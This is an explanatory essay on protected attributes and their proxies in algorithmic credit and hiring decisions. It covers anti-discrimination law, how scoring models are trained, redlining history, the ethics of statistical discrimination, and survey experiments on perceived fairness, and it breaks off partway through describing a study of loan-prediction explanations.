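# Protected attributes and their proxies in algorithmic decisions: why they cast doubt on a decision and why they are hard to detect

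## Background: protected attributes, scoring models and two kinds of discrimination

A protected attribute is a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, that law or social norms exclude from decisions about who gets a job, a loan or a home. A proxy is permitted information that stands in for such a trait. Suppose a lender rejects a loan application from a Black woman who lives in a mostly Black district. The lender has no record of her race, but the statistical model that rated her application used her postcode, which could have served as a proxy for race.

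She may reasonably suspect that someone at the lender chose the postcode because it reveals race. Or perhaps nobody intended that, and the model learned from old loans that people in her district default more often, so her neighbours' record lowered her rating. Or perhaps the postcode barely affected her rating, and the lender refused her because of her existing debts. She sees only the refusal and a form with her postcode on it, which fit all three explanations. To get beyond suspicion, she would need to know what the law forbids and how the lender built its model.

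### Which attributes, in which decisions

In American law, the list of protected attributes depends on what a person is applying for. In hiring, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to reject anyone because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Age and disability are covered by separate acts of 1967 and 1990. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (*Scope of prohibition* in the U.S. Code) covers the same five attributes plus marital status and age. It also protects people who get part of their income from public assistance or who have exercised their rights under consumer credit law. In housing, the Fair Housing Act of 1968 (*Discrimination in the sale or rental of housing and other prohibited practices* in the U.S. Code) covers race, color, religion, sex, national origin, disability and familial status, which mostly means having children at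 home. A companion section applies that list to home loans, so a rejected mortgage applicant can invoke both the credit act and the housing act.

These lists have grown. The credit act at first covered only sex and marital status, and Congress added race in 1976. Congress added sex to the housing act in 1974, and disability and families with children in 1988. An attribute is protected because of a political decision, and nothing in a lender's data distinguishes it from any other column.

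The protection also has exceptions. A lender may use age in a statistically sound scoring system, provided the system never counts an elderly applicant's age against them. An employer may insist on a particular sex, religion or national origin where the job requires it, but Title VII does not allow this for race.

The main counterpart on race in the European Union is the Race Equality Directive, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which covers employment, goods and services, and housing. Directive 2000/78/EC, adopted the same year, protects religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only at work. In 2008 the Commission proposed extending protection on those four grounds to services and housing. The member states must agree unanimously and had still not done so by 2025, when three delegations held general reservations, according to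 the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Directive on implementing the principle of equal treatment* (2025). Sex is covered by separate directives, including 2004/113/EC on goods and services.

A newer law fills part of the gap for consumer loans. Its Article 6, reproduced in LawPlayer's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 6* (2023), requires member states to ensure that the conditions for credit do not discriminate by nationality, place of residence or any ground in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include race, sex, disability and age. The reference to place of residence reads more naturally as a protection for borrowers who cross borders within the EU than as a ban on using postcodes, and lenders may in any case offer different conditions where objective criteria justify them. The directive excludes home loans, as the European Parliament's *Consumer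 credits* (2023) notes, and its application date was 20 November 2026.

Britain protects nine characteristics under a single statute, the Equality Act 2010. *Your rights under the Equality Act 2010*, a guide from the national equality regulator, the EHRC, lists them as race, sex, age, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage or civil partnership.

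### How a lender builds a scoring model

A lender builds a scoring model from records of people it lent to some years ago. For each borrower, it has a set of features, which are the pieces of information it held when it made the loan, such as income, existing debts, years in the current job and postcode. X stands for all the permitted features together. The lender also knows the outcome, Y, which equals 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid. The records may or may not include the protected attribute, A. A model that does not receive A as an input is called a blind model. The rejected applicant's lender never recorded race, so its model was almost certainly blind to race.

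Training means finding a formula that turns X into a good guess at Y. In logistic regression, a long-standing method in credit scoring, the formula multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ))

Here x₁ to xₖ are the individual features in X and w₀ to wₖ are the weights. The score is the model's estimate of the chance that this person will default. At the start the weights are arbitrary and the scores are useless. A computer then adjusts the weights so as to shrink the total error over all past cases, where the error on one case is

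−[Y · log(score) + (1 − Y) · log(1 − score)].

This error is small when the model gave a defaulter a high score or a repayer a low one, and very large when the model was confident and wrong. Newer methods replace the weighted sum with far more complex functions, but most train on the same principle. Any feature that helps reduce the error gets some influence on the score, whatever the reason it helps.

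In an invented example, a lender trains a scoring model on 10,000 old loans, 6,000 from a northern postcode and 4,000 from a southern one. Of these borrowers, 300 in the north and 480 in the south defaulted. If postcode is the model's only feature, the weights that minimise the error give everyone in the north a score of 0.05 and everyone in the south a score of 0.12, which are the default rates of the two areas. A real model would have dozens of features, and postcode would only shift a person's score somewhat.

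To turn scores into decisions, the lender needs a cut-off, which is a business choice. If a default costs nine times what a good loan earns, the lender breaks even on applicants with a score of 0.10, so it might lend to those below that score and refuse those above it. In the example, it would then refuse everyone in the south, including the 88 in every 100 who would have repaid.

The past cases call for caution in two ways. First, a lender learns how a loan turned out only if it made the loan, so the people it used to turn away are mostly missing from the data, and nobody can tell from the records whether earlier staff turned them away unfairly. Second, default is a fact about the borrower, but in hiring Y is often a manager's rating or a past decision to promote, so a model that predicts Y very well may be predicting somebody's opinion.

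### Two ways to discriminate

Disparate treatment is treating a person worse because of a protected attribute. The official notes to Britain's *Equality Act 2010* give the example of an employer who sees an African-sounding name on a job application, assumes the applicant is Black and rejects him for that reason. The applicant is in fact white, but the employer has still committed direct race discrimination, because the rejection was based on the race the employer perceived. The employer inferred race from the name, so a decision-maker can treat people differently by race without having any record of it.

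Disparate impact concerns a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Suppose that 70 percent of the invented lender's applicants from the southern postcode are Black, compared with 10 percent from the northern one, and that new applicants arrive in the same proportions as the old. Out of 10,000 applicants, 3,400 are Black, and the lender refuses 2,800 of them, or 82 percent. It refuses 1,200 of the other 6,600, or 18 percent. The lender therefore refuses Black applicants at more than four times the rate of other applicants, even though it applies the same rule to everyone and the model never received A.

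That gap alone does not make the rule unlawful, because a neutral rule can have a good reason behind it. Under Title VII, the complainant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job in question and "consistent with business necessity". Even if the employer succeeds, the complainant can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt, meaning another practice that would serve the employer's purpose with a smaller disparity. The Council of the European Union included a similar test in its race directive. An apparently neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means.

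European lawyers call the two kinds direct and indirect discrimination. The pairs match roughly, as Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, explain, but American law ties disparate treatment to intent or to an explicit classification, while European law can find direct discrimination where nobody meant any harm. Much hangs on which kind a case falls under. Title VII says outright that business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination, and European law allows only narrow excuses for direct discrimination. A lender that can prove its postcode rule predicts default has a serious answer to a charge of disparate impact. The same proof does little for it if the charge is disparate treatment. (How far each American statute reaches disparate impact at all, and how much of that the federal government now enforces, is in dispute.)

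Proxies are difficult to classify because they can involve either kind of discrimination. A proxy, P, is roughly a permitted feature, or a combination of features, that stands in for a protected attribute, though exact definitions differ in ways that matter. Weerts and colleagues note that in the United States the term originally described intentional discrimination, in which a decision-maker picked a neutral-looking criterion because it tracked race. In machine learning, the term also covers models that come to rely on such a criterion without anyone choosing it. The standard example of both senses is the postcode in a segregated city, because of a particular piece of American history.

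### Redlining

Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* (2023) defines redlining as denying people credit because of where they live, even if they personally qualify for the loan. During the 1920s, American academics and real-estate professionals came to judge a mortgage partly by the house's neighbourhood, and the neighbourhood partly by its residents' race. The federal government adopted this practice when it entered the mortgage market during the Depression.

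It did so through two agencies. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), founded in 1933, bought troubled mortgages and refinanced them on easier terms. The Federal Housing Administration, founded a year later, insured new loans from private lenders. HOLC is better remembered because of its maps. From 1935 its staff graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities from A to D and coloured the D areas red, including virtually every Black neighbourhood. NCRC's *Inequality map* quotes the agency's description of the red areas as "hazardous" and its advice that lenders refuse loans there or make them only "on a conservative basis".

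Since the 1980s many historians have treated these maps as the instrument that shut Black families out of home ownership. In *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021) make a strong case that this blames the wrong agency. The Housing Administration had destroyed its records of where the homes it insured stood, so they collected records of more than 16,000 loans from county offices in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro. HOLC lent to Black homeowners roughly in proportion to their numbers, and it had made 90 percent of its loans before the mapping began. The Housing Administration avoided the districts where most Black borrowers lived from the day it opened, and the maps did little to change that. In Baltimore only 25 Black households obtained a loan with its insurance between 1935 and 1940, compared with hundreds who borrowed from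 HOLC, according to the Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022). Many of the 25 lived in Morgan Park, an upscale district whose covenants barred white occupants. Three cities are a small sample for judging lending patterns, but HOLC made most of its loans before the mapping nationwide.

Congress had told the Housing Administration to insure only "economically sound" loans, and the agency's officials believed that property values fell when the racial make-up of a neighbourhood changed. Its early underwriting manuals therefore advised against insuring homes in areas that were racially mixed or might become so. Fishback and colleagues accept, based on later research, that the officials were right about prices, but add that the agency's own refusals probably made the effect worse. They also describe how savings and loan associations,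 whose leaders shared the same prejudices, managed the same risk without refusing whole neighbourhoods, by adjusting the down payment and the length of the loan.

Location was a crude stand-in for an individual borrower's race. Almost all Black residents of the mapped cities lived in red areas, but so did half the white residents of the major mapped cities. A lender that avoided those areas would turn away nearly every Black applicant and many white ones, and could truthfully say it had never asked anyone's race.

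The Fair Housing Act outlawed race-based redlining in 1968, but many people doubted that the practice had stopped, and two more laws followed. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 made certain lenders report data on their mortgage applications and loans, which lets regulators look for signs of discrimination (Minneapolis Fed, *Fair lending laws and the CRA*). The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 addressed unequal access to credit and required bank regulators to review banks' lending (Federal Reserve History, *Community Reinvestment Act of 1977*, 2023).

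The Federal Reserve Board classes redlining as disparate treatment in its enforcement work. Its definition, quoted in Federal Reserve History, covers a lender that gives unequal access to credit, or unequal terms, because of the race or another prohibited characteristic of an area's residents. This plainly covers an official who excludes a district because Black families live there. It is much less clear whether it covers a model that gives the same district a lower score because earlier borrowers there defaulted, if nobody at the lender considered race.

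## Why access to forbidden information makes a decision suspect

The woman who was refused a loan has no evidence that anyone considered her race, only that the lender had her postcode. Whether that entitles her to distrust the refusal depends on an argument in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), which discusses when a decision-maker owes someone an explanation.

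Explanations take time. A doctor who justified every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, so hospitals ask this of new doctors but not of experienced ones. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, society insists on an explanation when three conditions hold. First, the decision must affect somebody other than the person who made it, so an investor may owe an explanation for losing a client's money but not for losing their own. Second, knowing about an error must be useful, for instance because the victim could get compensation. A casino gains nothing by asking a lucky gambler why he bet on a particular number. Third, there must be some reason to suspect an error.

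A reason to suspect a decision can come from the outcome, as when two apparently identical applicants get different answers, or from the context, as when company directors stand to gain from their own decision. It can also come from the inputs, when the decision-maker relies on something irrelevant or leaves out something necessary. For example, a surgeon might postpone an operation because of the phase of the moon, or a lender might never check an applicant's credit report. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also include inputs that social norms forbid. A decision-maker's access to an applicant's race or gender, or to a proxy for either, "adds to our suspicion that the decision was improper".

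Spelled out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Certain attributes must not count in decisions about loans, jobs and homes.
2. A decision-maker who has such an attribute, or a proxy for it, may use it.
3. So having it makes it more likely that the decision was improper.
4. So the people affected may withhold their trust until the decision-maker explains.

This conclusion gives the applicant grounds to ask only a narrow question, which is whether the lender would have approved her if she had lived elsewhere. The question is narrow because Doshi-Velez and colleagues define an explanation as an account that lets an observer tell how far a particular input influenced the result. They also treat suspicion as a matter of degree, so weaker evidence justifies an inquiry when an injury is serious and easy to put right, and strong suspicion justifies one even when the harm is minor.

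American officials reason similarly about hiring. Lawyers at the EEOC (2002), the federal commission that enforces Title VII, wrote in a letter to a member of the public that an employer does not automatically break the law by asking applicants about race. But they called such questions "suspect" because it is reasonable to assume that employers ask every question for a purpose and act on the answers. An employer can rebut the assumption by showing that it did not use the information to select people, or that the question concerned a valid criterion for the job. Employers that need the data to monitor recruitment can collect it on a tear-off sheet, which someone detaches before the person choosing applicants sees the form. The letter describes a stricter rule for disability, which employers may not ask about at all before making an offer, regardless of how they would use the answer.

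### Why forbid an attribute that predicts?

The phase of the moon is a bad reason to postpone surgery because it has no bearing on how the operation will go. Race and sex, by contrast, help to predict many of the things that banks and employers want to know, as Hellman (2025) points out in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, although courts sometimes describe them as irrelevant to whether a person will repay a loan or do a job well. The law forbids using them even when that would be rational. Grouping race with the moon therefore hides the difficult part of the first premise, which is explaining why a decision-maker should have to ignore useful information.

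Economists call the rational kind of discrimination "statistical discrimination", which means using a true average about a group to guess something about one of its members. A standard example is an employer who avoids hiring young women because some of them will take time off to have children. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) notes that some economists also call this "efficient discrimination", since it is the best guess available to someone without better information about the individual.

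The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required female employees to make pension contributions 14.84 percent higher than men's, because women live longer on average and their pensions therefore cost more. Both sides accepted the statistics, but the US Supreme Court still found sex discrimination in its 1978 Manhart judgment, reproduced on FindLaw. It held that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" to disadvantage a person whom it does not fit. Many of the women would die earlier than the average man, after taking home less pay throughout their working lives and getting nothing in return.

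The department replied that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. The Court answered that insurance always involves such subsidies. It said that the healthy subsidise the sick, the unmarried subsidise pensions for the married, and only habit makes one subsidy look less fair than another. This answer works well for pensions but less well for credit, where lenders score each applicant to stop good risks from paying for bad ones.

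The Court's reasoning appeals to the popular idea that people have a claim to be treated as individuals. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, discusses an objection from the philosopher Frederick Schauer. An employer who rejects smokers because they are less productive on average could switch to an aptitude test, which seems more individual. But the employer would still be generalising, from test scores to performance, and some people who do badly on the test would have done the job well. Every scoring model generalises in this way, and gives the same score to any two people with the same features. So if generalising is what makes a decision wrong, a credit score based only on existing debts is as bad as one based on race. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, tries to save the idea by reading it as a demand to respect people's autonomy, which leaves room for generalisation.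 Beeghly, in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, argues that the idea fails as a theory of wrongful stereotyping however one interprets it.

Whether people choose an attribute does not determine whether it is protected. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen discusses a principle under which people should not suffer disadvantage for something that does not reflect their own choices, which would cover race and sex. But people can change their religion or marital status, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* observes, and can still be victims of discrimination over either. Lenders also freely count things that applicants had little say in, such as a low income that stems from a bad school.

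Other accounts locate the wrong in the decider's mental state. Larry Alexander originally located it in a false belief that the victim has a lower moral worth, and Eidelson, in later work, in a failure to give the victim's interests the same weight as other people's. These accounts explain what is wrong with a hostile employer. They apply less easily to a lender who thinks everyone equal and only wants to predict defaults, and least easily to a model, which has no beliefs or attitudes. Binns allows two exceptions. The people who built a model may have deliberately introduced a bias or carelessly overlooked one, and a model trained on past human decisions may reflect the contempt behind them. Outside such cases, he concludes, these accounts do not transfer naturally to algorithms.

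The objection may instead be to the decision's effects. If past discrimination left Black families with less wealth, a lender that refuses them loans for that reason widens the gap. The Federal Housing Administration's refusals probably had a similar effect, depressing the prices that it cited to justify them. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) summarizes the legal scholar Tarunabh Khaitan as arguing that decision-makers should not entrench such gaps, even with a statistical justification, because the law aims to close them. One difficulty with this objection is that a single refusal contributes almost nothing to a national pattern. Another is that some discrimination seems wrong without doing any harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who fires a woman because he dislikes women, and convincingly blames her performance. Nobody learns the truth and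 she finds a better-paid job, but most people would still say that he wronged her.

Hellman argues instead that using race or sex against someone tends to express that they are inferior, because of how people have used those traits in the past, whereas using the first letter of their surname does not. On this view, neither the decider's motives nor the consequences determine whether the decision is wrong. Critics respond with the case of a tourist who utters a slur without knowing what it means. If nobody is hurt and the tourist is blameless, it is hard to see what is left to object to, which suggests that the wrong lies in harm or bad attitudes after all. It is also unclear what a weight in a scoring model expresses if no applicant ever sees it.

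Sophia Moreau adds deliberative freedom, an interest often missing from other accounts. People should be able to decide where to live, whom to associate with and how to present themselves without always having to treat their race or sex as a burden. Using postcodes in credit decisions can limit this freedom, since a Black family that expects worse credit in a Black district has to weigh that when choosing a home. Her critics reply that a trait becomes such a constant burden only where a group already faces disadvantage in many parts of life, so the group's low standing is the underlying wrong. Moreau counts that low standing as a separate wrong, and exclusion from the basic goods people need to take part in society as equals as another.

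None of these reasons is generally accepted, but the argument from access needs only one of them to be sound. Which one is right matters more for models than for people. If using a protected attribute is wrong because of the decider's attitude, there may be nothing wrong with a model's use of race when it learned this by itself, unless its builders were at fault. But if the use is wrong because it entrenches disadvantage or reduces people's freedom, it can still be wrong even though the model has no mind.

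*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that American constitutional law treats government decisions based on race or gender as presumptively suspect but allows limited use of such attributes for a compelling public interest. The premise that these attributes must not count therefore means that they must not count without a special justification, which is still enough to make an unexplained use worrying.

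### Two complaints about one input

Doshi-Velez and colleagues treat access to information about race as a sign of a possible error. This conflates two complaints the rejected applicant might make.

She might say that she was a good risk and that prejudice, or a crude stand-in for it, led the lender to misjudge her. Here the forbidden input matters as evidence that the lender got her chance of default wrong. The lender could partly answer her by showing that its model is accurate and that applicants with her score and debts default as often as it predicts.

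Or she might say that the lender should not have used her race, or a proxy for it, however well it predicted. This complaint is about the use itself, so showing that the prediction was accurate does not answer it. The Los Angeles department lost its case even though its mortality tables were sound.

The lender might answer that the postcode made no difference because it would have refused her anyway over her debts. That settles the first complaint, since no mistake by the lender then cost her the loan, but it may not settle the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a manager who fires a woman because she is a woman, when a more senior manager would have fired her anyway for passing secrets to a competitor. The first manager still seems to have discriminated against her. So an explanation of the lender's decision should include whether the postcode counted against her,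 as well as whether the decision would have been different without it.

### How much does access prove?

The step from the second premise to the third is a claim about probability, and invented figures make it easier to check. Take 1,000 loan decisions and suppose that 50 of them, or 5 percent, are improper, meaning that a forbidden attribute influenced them without justification. Suppose also that the lender held some revealing piece of information in 80 percent of the improper cases and 20 percent of the proper ones. It then held the information in 40 improper cases and 190 proper ones. Out of those 230 decisions, 40 are improper, or about 17 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

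P(improper | held) = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 0.17

Learning that the lender held the information more than triples the probability of impropriety, and still leaves it nearly five times as likely that the decision was proper. This is about the right strength for the argument's conclusion. A 17 percent chance of discrimination is a reason to ask for an explanation and a poor basis for a verdict. (Courts have their own rules about who must prove what.)

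The result depends on the gap between 80 and 20, because the information has to turn up more often behind improper decisions than behind proper ones. Postcodes show no such gap. Every lender has its customers' addresses for correspondence, so all 50 improper decisions and all 950 proper ones involve a known postcode. Learning that a particular lender held a postcode therefore leaves the probability that its decision was improper at 5 percent.

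The same reasoning explains why the inference works better in hiring. An employer has few innocent reasons to ask about an applicant's race, so few proper decisions will follow such a question. The EEOC's standing guidance, *Pre-Employment Inquiries and Race*, says that asking for this information over the telephone could probably never be justified. A telephone call has no tear-off sheet to separate the answer from the application, and the person who hears the answer may be the one who decides. An employer that asks has gone out of its way to learn something it should not need, which gives an applicant more reason for suspicion than the presence of the information in a file.

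Access can even point the other way. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) considers a firm that predicts which salespeople will sell most, in order to send them its best clients. Managers' ratings of the staff turn out to predict future sales for men but not for women. A model that knows each person's sex can learn to disregard the ratings of women, whereas a model without it has to apply one rule to everybody and will pass over able women whom their managers underrated. If careful firms held data on sex mainly for this purpose, finding it in a firm's records would be mildly reassuring. (Whether the law allows a model to use it like this is a separate matter.)

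When everybody holds the information, suspicion has to rest on its use, meaning how much it changed the score. Suppose an auditor could rerun each of the 1,000 decisions with a different postcode, and found that this reversed 60 percent of the improper decisions and 10 percent of the proper ones. The reversed decisions would include 30 improper and 95 proper ones, so a reversed decision would have a 24 percent probability of being improper, compared with 5 percent for all decisions. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show how evidence of use can help identify improper decisions even when everybody has access.

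The extent of use matters because training gives a little influence to any feature that reduces the error, so a model that has postcodes will nearly always use them somewhat. If the applicant learned that the lender's model "uses postcode", she would learn little more than that the lender knew her address. Even heavy use of postcodes is ambiguous in a way that heavy use of recorded race would not be. The postcode might matter because it carries information about race, because house prices in the district are falling and borrowers there cannot sell when they get into financial trouble, or for both reasons.

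The applicant can see that the lender had access to the forbidden information, but only the lender can see whether that information was used. She still has grounds to ask if she can point to a suspicious outcome, such as somebody with similar debts in another district getting a loan, or the lender refusing Black applicants at four times the rate of others, as in the invented example earlier. Because a refused loan is a serious matter, she should also need less evidence before the lender has to answer.

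### Why "the decider never saw it" reassures less about a model

A decision should be less suspect when the decision-maker lacked the forbidden information. In the first set of figures, the lender lacked it in 770 decisions, of which only 10 (1.3 percent) were improper. The tear-off sheet is based on the same reasoning. The EEOC letter cites Robinson v. Adams, a 1987 appeal decision which found that an employer had not violated Title VII because the applicant's race appeared only on a separate sheet and the person screening applications did not know it.

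Not having been told an applicant's race is usually a strong defence for a human accused of basing a decision on it. There are exceptions, such as an employer who guesses race from a name. But a loan officer who sees only income, debts and a postcode would have to deliberately work out each applicant's race. An officer without a motive won't do that, and most officers wouldn't know how to do it well.

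If race helped predict default in the past loans used for training, any combination of permitted features that carries the same information will also reduce the model's error, and training will tend to find it. Hellman stresses that the system uses these substitutes because they help with its task, not because it "wants" to discriminate. If the lender deletes postcodes, the next-best substitutes gain influence. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that a system can recover a person's age, gender and social class from shopping patterns. A model may have hundreds of such features for each applicant, far more than a loan officer could hold in mind.

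The absence of race from a model's inputs is reassuring only if proper decisions come from such "blind" models more often than improper ones do. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 decisions are improper, and that blind models made 90 percent of the proper decisions and also 90 percent of the improper ones, because they had found substitutes for race. Then 45 of the 900 decisions made by blind models are improper, which is the same 5 percent as among all the decisions. Even if a lender truthfully says that its model never received race, the applicant has no more reason to think the decision was proper.

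A loan officer asked to explain a refusal may misremember, or may sincerely give a reason that was not the real one. With a model, an auditor can run the same application twice, changing one input, and see how the score changes. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think that this makes the kinds of explanation now legally required of people largely feasible for AI systems, provided that somebody has planned for it and kept the data. But changing one input does not reveal whether a mixture of other inputs is acting as a proxy for race, and nobody can look for proxies for an attribute that the lender never recorded. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore recommend that the law let designers collect protected attributes for testing, while withholding them from whoever makes the final decision. The applicant's lender never asked about race, so it has no such records to test its model against.

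## Experiments on how people judge the use of sensitive information

The rejected applicant may have good reason to suspect a lender that had her postcode, but people do not always become distrustful when they have reason to. To test how people react, researchers have described decisions about insurance, bail or loans to volunteers and varied the information they gave them. Most of these studies measure whether people approve of a decision, call it fair or go along with it, and only a few include direct questions about trust.

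### When a risk statistic turns out to follow race

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied "forbidden base rates" in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. A base rate is how common something is in a group, such as the share of houses in a district that catch fire each year. A statistician would normally use that share to estimate the risk to any one house. A base rate is forbidden when using it would offend a community's moral convictions, even if it is accurate.

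In one experiment, 330 people played insurance agents in Columbus, Ohio. According to the company's figures, the yearly chance of fire damage was 1 in 1,000 in the safest zone, 1 in 500 in a middle zone and 1 in 100 in the riskiest. To make a fair profit, the company needed to charge $100, $200 and $1,000 in those zones, or $430 if everyone paid the same. Each participant set a price for a homeowner in the riskiest zone. Some then learned that 70 percent of that zone's residents were Black, compared with 10 percent in the safest zone, and could change their price.

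Of the 140 participants who learned this, 38 lowered the price. They were 27 of the 52 people who had scored as liberal on an earlier questionnaire about race, 9 of the 40 moderates and 2 of the 48 conservatives. Liberals cut the price by $190 on average and everyone else by $22. Eleven people, nine of them conservatives, raised it. Liberals who had learned about the link with race also became keener to attend events such as an African American art show or a rally for racial equality. Tetlock and colleagues call this "moral cleansing", an effort to reaffirm one's values after violating them. The effect was just as strong among people who had already had the chance to correct their price.

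Few of the objections concerned accuracy. In a companion experiment, 199 undergraduates judged an insurance executive who was deciding how to serve six towns, three of which had high rates of fire and burglary. Liberals supported equal prices more strongly when the high-risk towns were 85 percent Black than when they were 85 percent white. But they were no more likely than other participants to dispute the risk figures or to argue that equal prices would be more profitable in the long run. They thought the company should not use the figures even if accurate, which is close to the US Supreme Court's reasoning about women's pensions.

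These results show that some people will withdraw a decision they were content with once they learn that it is correlated with race, though nearly three quarters of those who learned about the link did not lower their price. The wording of the question also encouraged participants to change their decision by mentioning that some decision-makers feel a need to do so at this point. No real money was at stake, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate sincere conviction from a wish to look good.

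### What makes a feature seem fair to use

In the insurance experiments, the researchers pointed out the link with race. Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, examined how people judge a feature when nobody points out such a link. They surveyed 576 Americans about COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Judges in Broward County, Florida, use it in bail decisions. Participants rated how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information that the program collects. Race and sex were not among them, but several could act as proxies.

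Participants also rated every feature on eight properties, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the factor by which the odds of calling a feature fair were multiplied for each extra point on a property, holding the other properties constant. A factor above 1 means that people who rated the feature higher on that property were more likely to think its use fair.

| Property of the feature | Factor |
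|---|---|
| It is relevant to the decision | 2.47 |
| It can cause the outcome (here, breaching bail) | 1.29 |
| It can be assessed reliably | 1.27 |
| A person can change it by choice | 1.18 |
| It is private | 0.95 |
| Using it can cause a vicious cycle | 0.84 |
| Using it can harm legally protected groups | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Membership of a protected group can cause it | 1.03 (not significant) |

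The properties in the last two rows are the survey's closest measures of whether a feature is a proxy, and neither had a reliable effect. Relevance had by far the largest effect. A simple statistical model using only the eight ratings could predict with about 88 percent accuracy whether someone would call a feature fair.

Participants did object to some features that could stand in for race. Among the 196 recruited from an online work platform, 64 percent thought it unfair to use the safety of a defendant's neighbourhood, and 67 percent the criminal records of family and friends. Only 3 percent objected to using the defendant's own record. Judging by the table, participants probably objected to neighbourhood safety mainly because they thought it had little to do with whether a particular person would breach bail. If people think about loans in the same way, a lender could persuade many of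 them to accept the use of postcodes by showing that postcodes predict default, but postcodes could still be proxies.

The table may overstate the effect of relevance, because someone who sees neighbourhood as a stand-in for race may call it irrelevant for that reason. An effect of race would then appear in the analysis as an effect of relevance. Participants also disagreed widely about which features result from belonging to a protected group. The survey only recorded opinions, so it cannot show that changing someone's mind about relevance would change their judgement of fairness. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues do not expect the exact figures to hold outside this scenario.

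### Blind algorithms, once people know the cost

People object much more uniformly when a tool uses race openly. Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021), in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, asked 1,009 people, representative of the US population by age, sex and ethnicity, to choose between two tools for assessing defendants before trial. For half of them, one tool was blind to race and the other took it into account. The other half had the same choice about gender. Among people who received no further information, 90 percent preferred the race-blind tool and 65 percent the gender-blind one. (Only about 60 people answered each version of the question in this condition, so the percentages are approximate.)

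Other participants first read a passage about experts who thought that race-blind tools could hurt Black defendants. The experts argued that police often arrest Black men for minor violations and let white men go, so three earlier arrests are weaker evidence that a Black man is dangerous. A race-blind tool treats the two men alike and overestimates the Black man's risk. On average, people who read this were roughly neutral instead of strongly preferring the race-blind tool. A passage about women, who commit fewer violent crimes than men with similar records, had a smaller effect in the same direction. The researchers repeated the experiment with 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers, whose views shifted by similar amounts.

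Another group saw numbers instead of an argument. The blind tool always released 50 of every 100 defendants, whether Black or white, while the tool with access to race released anywhere from 30 to 70 of every 100 Black defendants. Support for using race rose with the number of Black defendants released. People who were told that the tool would release fewer Black defendants answered almost exactly as people who had been told nothing did. Nyarko and colleagues infer that people initially assume a tool with access to race will use it against Black defendants. If so, part of the objection to using race is a prediction about what the tool will do, and evidence can change that prediction.

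When participants without further information were offered two reasons for not using race, only about a quarter chose avoiding harm to Black defendants. The rest chose treating people as individuals. People who chose treating people as individuals still became more willing to use race after reading the passage, though their views changed less than those of the others.

Accuracy can also affect whether people think using sensitive information is fair. In an earlier survey of 100 online workers that Nyarko and colleagues describe, 21 percent thought it fair to use race in bail predictions, and 42 percent thought it fair if using race made the predictions more accurate.

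The shift in opinion might not last through a real debate. Participants read only the case for using race, with no warning that officials might abuse the information, and answered immediately. The numbers also persuaded people less than the passage did, perhaps because the story about arrests was easier to relate to, so the size of the shift depends on how the case is presented.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, found more persistent disagreement. Their 1,193 participants read about an algorithm that helped make hiring or bail decisions. Depending on the version, it treated all groups equally, favoured historically privileged groups or favoured historically marginalised ones. People of all political leanings and backgrounds approved of equal treatment and condemned favouring the privileged.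 In hiring, liberals rated an algorithm that favoured the marginalised as highly as one that treated everyone equally, while conservatives rated it as badly as one that favoured the privileged. In bail decisions, racial minorities and the dominant racial group split in the same way.

Some participants first read that hiring or bail decisions had long been unjust to certain groups, but this made no difference to their views. Information may have mattered in the earlier experiment because it presented race as a way to correct a mistaken estimate of risk. Lima and colleagues described an algorithm that preferred one of two people with similar qualifications or criminal records, which looks more like a favour than a correction. They also deliberately left the groups unnamed, and participants disagreed about who counted as marginalised.

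### Proxies that people miss

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) compared reactions to a protected attribute and to a proxy for it. The 350 American participants looked at loan applicants, saw a model's prediction for each one and then made their own. Some participants saw the applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. The researchers had trained the models to disadvantage women. In each set of ten applicants, the model predicted that three of the five men would repay on time, but only two of the five women.

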